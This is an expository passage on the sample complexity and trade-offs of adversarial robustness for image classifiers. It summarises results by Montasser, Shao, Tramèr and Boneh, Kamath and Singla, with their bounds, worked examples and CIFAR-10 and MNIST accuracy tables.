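Suppose that only $2m$ of the inputs occur, each equally often, and that one classifier in the class has no flaws near any of them, so its adversarial risk is zero. After $m$ examples, the learner can avoid flaws near the inputs it has seen, but it must still choose a classifier with $m$ flaws near other inputs, and the examples don't show which of those inputs occur. On average, at least half of the flaws are near inputs that occur, so the expected adversarial risk is at least 25%. By combining such classes for every $m$,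 Montasser and colleagues obtain a class that no method of this kind can learn from any number of examples.

In this example, a majority vote of any three classifiers has no flaws, because at least two of them label every point correctly. The vote itself is not in the class. Montasser and colleagues prove that a vote of this kind works for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation set:

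1. They train many classifiers on small subsets of the examples, so that each is robust on its own subset.
2. They treat perturbed inputs that all these classifiers label in the same way as one, which leaves a finite list.
3. They combine classifiers by boosting, which concentrates on the perturbed inputs that earlier classifiers got wrong, until the vote is correct on the whole list.

A small number of examples determines the final vote, so it cannot simply have memorised the training set. If some classifier in the class has zero adversarial risk, the number of examples needed for a risk of at most $\tau$ is, up to logarithmic factors, at most proportional to

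$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}\cdot\mathrm{VC}^*}{\tau}.$$

$\mathrm{VC}^*$ is the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. For linear classifiers it is at most proportional to the VC dimension, but for other classes it can be exponentially larger. If no classifier in the class is perfect, $\tau$ becomes $\tau^2$.

When every perturbation set has at most $k$ members, a factor of about $\log k$ can replace $\mathrm{VC}^*$. An earlier bound grew with $k\log k$. For a text of 100 characters, allowing five substitutions instead of one raises $k$, the number of reachable texts, from about 2,600 to 890 trillion, but $\log_2 k$ rises only from about 11 to 50.

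These results concern the number of examples needed, not computing time, and finding a classifier that is robust on even a small subset can be computationally hard. Because the class with hidden flaws is artificial, it doesn't prove that adversarial training of neural networks must fail, but it may explain why networks often lose more accuracy between training and test data under attack than on unaltered inputs.

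### When a group preserves the labels

Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, ask how many fewer examples a learner needs if the true label is the same throughout each orbit. They measure ordinary error, not adversarial risk. They also study data augmentation, which adds every transformed copy of the training examples and then picks from the class a classifier that fits them all.

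They define two versions of the VC dimension. Both count only inputs from different orbits:

- $\mathrm{VC}_{ao}$, the dimension across orbits, is the largest number of such inputs that the class can label in every possible way.
- $\mathrm{VC}_o$, the dimension of orbits, also requires each labelling to come from a classifier that is constant on the orbits of those inputs.

For the group of quarter-turns, both new dimensions can be as small as a quarter of the VC dimension. Suppose the data consist of ten upright pictures, and the class can label all 40 rotated versions in any way. The VC dimension is then 40, but both new dimensions are 10.

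In the most favourable setting, some classifier in the class is correct on the data and on all transformed copies. Data augmentation then needs about $\mathrm{VC}_{ao}/\tau$ examples, while the best possible method needs about $\mathrm{VC}_o/\tau$. Augmentation can still need fewer examples than methods designed without knowledge of the group. For every class, there is a group with $\mathrm{VC}_{ao}$ at most 5 for which any such method needs at least about $\mathrm{VC}/\tau$ examples.

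An example with an even smaller group, containing only "keep the sign" and "flip the sign", shows why augmentation isn't optimal. Let the inputs be ±1, ±2, ±3 and ±4. Each classifier in the class labels exactly two of the positive numbers 1 and everything else 0. Suppose that only the inputs 1 and 2 occur, both with label 0, and that the learner has seen only the input 1. Augmentation adds −1 with label 0, which every classifier already predicts. The learner must still label two of the numbers 2, 3 and 4 as 1, and may well include 2. A better method would use the fact that every classifier labels −2 as 0 and that 2 must have the same label as −2. It needs no examples, and $\mathrm{VC}_o$ is 0, while $\mathrm{VC}_{ao}$ is 2.

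In a less favourable setting, some classifier is correct on all inputs that occur but may be wrong on their transformed copies. The best method then needs about $\mathrm{VC}_{ao}/\tau$ examples and must keep track of which examples are original. Augmentation can do worse than ordinary training here. Shao and colleagues give the example of photographs in which land birds always appear on land and water birds always on water, with a transformation that swaps the background. There are only two classifiers to choose from, and both use only the background but give opposite answers. One labelled photograph is enough to identify the correct classifier, but after augmentation both fit the data equally badly.

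This harm exists only because the test photographs all have the usual background. If an attacker can swap the background, both classifiers have an adversarial risk of 100%, so it is correct that augmentation does not favor either one.

Shao and colleagues show that $\mathrm{VC}_{ao}$ still determines the number of examples when no classifier in the class is correct on all the data, with $\tau^2$ in place of $\tau$. The table shows which results require a group. All sample sizes omit logarithmic factors.

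| Method | Type of error | Changes covered | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, if a robust classifier exists in the class | Adversarial risk | Any perturbation set | At most VC · VC* / τ |
| Best method, if a classifier is correct on all transformed copies | Ordinary error | Any set that includes "no change" | VC_o / τ |
| Data augmentation, under the same assumption | Ordinary error | Groups | At most VC_ao / τ |
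| Best method, if a classifier is correct only on the inputs that occur | Ordinary error | Any set that includes "no change" | VC_ao / τ |

Rotations limited to 30° and scaling by factors near one do not form groups, so the theorem on augmentation does not cover them. Shao and colleagues leave open what augmentation guarantees for such sets.

### A Gaussian model with two attackers

Having enough examples for each kind of attack does not ensure that one classifier can withstand both. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that in a simple model it cannot. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

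$$x_0\sim N(y,\,1/\alpha^2), \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim N(y\eta,\,1), \qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}.$$

For $\alpha = 2$ and $d = 200$, $\eta$ is about 0.14. The sign of the strong feature and the sign of the sum of the weak features each give the right label 97.7% of the time.

One attacker may change every feature by up to $2\eta$. This can shift each weak feature's average from $\eta$ to $-\eta$, so that together the weak features indicate the wrong label. The strong feature hardly changes, so a classifier should rely on it.

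The other attacker rotates and shifts the input. Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a grid, like pixels, and model this attack as a permutation that moves $x_0$ to one of $N$ positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give $7\times7 = 49$ positions. Rearranging the weak features does not change their distribution, so this attacker gains only by hiding $x_0$. A classifier should therefore ignore every position where $x_0$ might be.

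Their theorem states that for every classifier, the average of the two adversarial risks is at least

$$\tfrac12 - O\big(1/\sqrt N\big).$$

For $\alpha = 2$, $N = 49$ and at least 200 weak features, a separate classifier for each attacker can keep the error below 10%, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%, barely better than guessing.

The proof shows that the two attackers can produce nearly identical inputs from opposite labels. Starting from label −1, the noise attacker makes the weak features look like those of label +1 and leaves the strong feature negative. Starting from label +1, the rotation attacker moves the strong feature in among the weak ones and replaces it with a weak feature that happens to look like a negative strong feature. The weak features still look like those of label +1. A classifier must give both inputs the same label, so it is wrong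 about one of them.

The number of positions, $N$, matters because the attacker needs a suitable weak feature to replace $x_0$. With shifts of only one pixel, $N$ is 9. If the gap between the lower bound and 50% is proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, the bound falls from 42.5% to roughly 33%.

### The cost in experiments

Tramèr and Boneh also trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. One attack added ℓ∞ noise with a radius of 0.3 for MNIST and 4/255 for CIFAR-10. The other used a grid search over rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to 3 pixels. The table shows average accuracy under the two attacks and accuracy when the attacker may choose either one for each image. The last row shows the best that one network could do if it matched both specialised networks.

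| Training | MNIST, average | MNIST, either | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| On noise | 45.8% | 0.2% | 40.0% | 8.7% |
| On rotations and shifts | 47.3% | 0.0% | 41.3% | 0.0% |
| On the worse attack for each image | 87.6% | 83.8% | 72.4% | 65.7% |
| No trade-off | 93.0% | 91.4% | 76.8% | 71.0% |

Training on one attack gave almost no protection against the other, but training on both worked fairly well. When the attacker could choose either attack, accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points on MNIST and 5.3 on CIFAR-10. This trade-off is far milder than the near-total conflict in the Gaussian model.

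Even this trade-off may be avoidable. The CIFAR-10 networks trained on both attacks reached 100% accuracy in training, so their errors on new images may come from having too few training examples. Tramèr and Boneh point out that rotated CIFAR-10 pictures have black corners. A system could achieve the best possible average by sending pictures with black corners to the network trained on rotations and all others to the network trained on noise, but adversarial training did not produce this solution.

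The model also differs from real images in a more basic way. Its weak features are independent and equally informative in any arrangement, so only position distinguishes the strong feature from them. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels form shapes that move together, so a network can recognise a wheel a few pixels from its usual place, but no classifier in the model can reliably find $x_0$ once it has moved. Tramèr and Boneh say that their distributions are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily prove that adversarial examples are inevitable.

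An attacker can also rotate an image and add noise to it, as Engstrom and colleagues did. Tramèr and Boneh made the attacker split a fixed budget between the two, for example by using half the range of rotations and half the noise. Accuracy still fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. A small rotation may cause most of the errors that a large one does, which leaves part of the budget for noise. Mixing two kinds of additive noise helped the attacker much less, reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.1% to 58.0%.

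### Random rotations

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, study random rotations instead of the worst ones. In their model, $x_0$ equals the true label with probability $p$ and stays fixed at the centre, while a rotation moves the weak features around it in a cycle. If a classifier has accuracy $s$ on randomly rotated inputs, they prove that its accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack is at most

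$$1-\frac{1-p}{p}\,s.$$

For $p = 0.51$, a classifier with 97% accuracy on rotated inputs has at most 7% accuracy under attack. For $p = 0.9$, the limit is 89%, and a classifier that uses only $x_0$ has 90% accuracy both on rotated inputs and under attack.

The theorem therefore reveals little about rotation. Its proof, in the *Supplementary Material*, takes a known trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness to noise and applies it to each rotated version of the data. That trade-off implies that no classifier in this model can exceed an accuracy of $p$ under attack. When $p$ is close to one half, no classifier can resist the noise well, even without rotation.

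Their experiments are more informative. The table shows results for one network design on CIFAR-10, with random rotations of up to 180° in either direction and ℓ∞ noise of radius 8/255.

| Training | Unaltered | Rotated | Under noise attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.05% |
| Rotations | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0.0% |
| Noise | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| Rotations, then noise | 81.0% | 33.2% | 45.8% |
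| Both at once | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| Rotations, then both with gradually stronger noise and wider angles | 66.6% | 63.0% | 37.2% |

Training on noise after rotations erased what the network had learned about rotations. Training on both at once preserved some of each but greatly reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures. Rotating the pictures lowered this network's accuracy by only one more point, so its main problem was recognising even unrotated pictures. Gradually raising the difficulty improved all three figures, so the training method caused part of the apparent trade-off. The remaining gap is large, but full rotations are a much harder task than the 30° tilts that Tramèr and Boneh used.

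### Which kinds of robustness conflict

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) examines networks with built-in invariance to circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one side reappear on the other. A linear classifier with this invariance must give every pixel the same weight, so it can use only the image's average brightness.

Suppose a linear, shift-invariant classifier has to distinguish a white dot from a black dot on a grey background of 28 by 28 pixels, with values of 1, −1 and 0. Its score is the sum of all pixels, and an ℓ2 change of only 1/28, or about 0.04, can bring that score to zero. If the dot is always in the same place, a classifier that uses only that pixel withstands any change shorter than 1. The weakness comes from combining invariance with linearity. A rule that finds the most similar picture among all shifted copies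 of both dots is also shift-invariant, and it withstands changes of up to about 0.71. Singla and colleagues show that wide shift-invariant networks produce linear boundaries in some simple cases, so a network may not learn this more robust rule.

More recent evidence suggests that the trade-off can run mainly in one direction. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) considers 21 attacks and starts from a CIFAR-10 network that already resists ℓ∞ noise. Further training on ℓp noise improved robustness to most "semantic" attacks, which include natural kinds of image damage, while training on most semantic attacks reduced robustness to ℓp noise. The starting point may explain part of this asymmetry, since the network had ℓ∞ robustness to lose, and Kamath and colleagues found that later training erased earlier robustness.

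Some pairs of perturbation types cannot conflict. For example, if pixel values lie between 0 and 1, a model robust to ℓ∞ noise of size $\varepsilon$ is also robust to elementwise scaling by factors within $\varepsilon$ of one.
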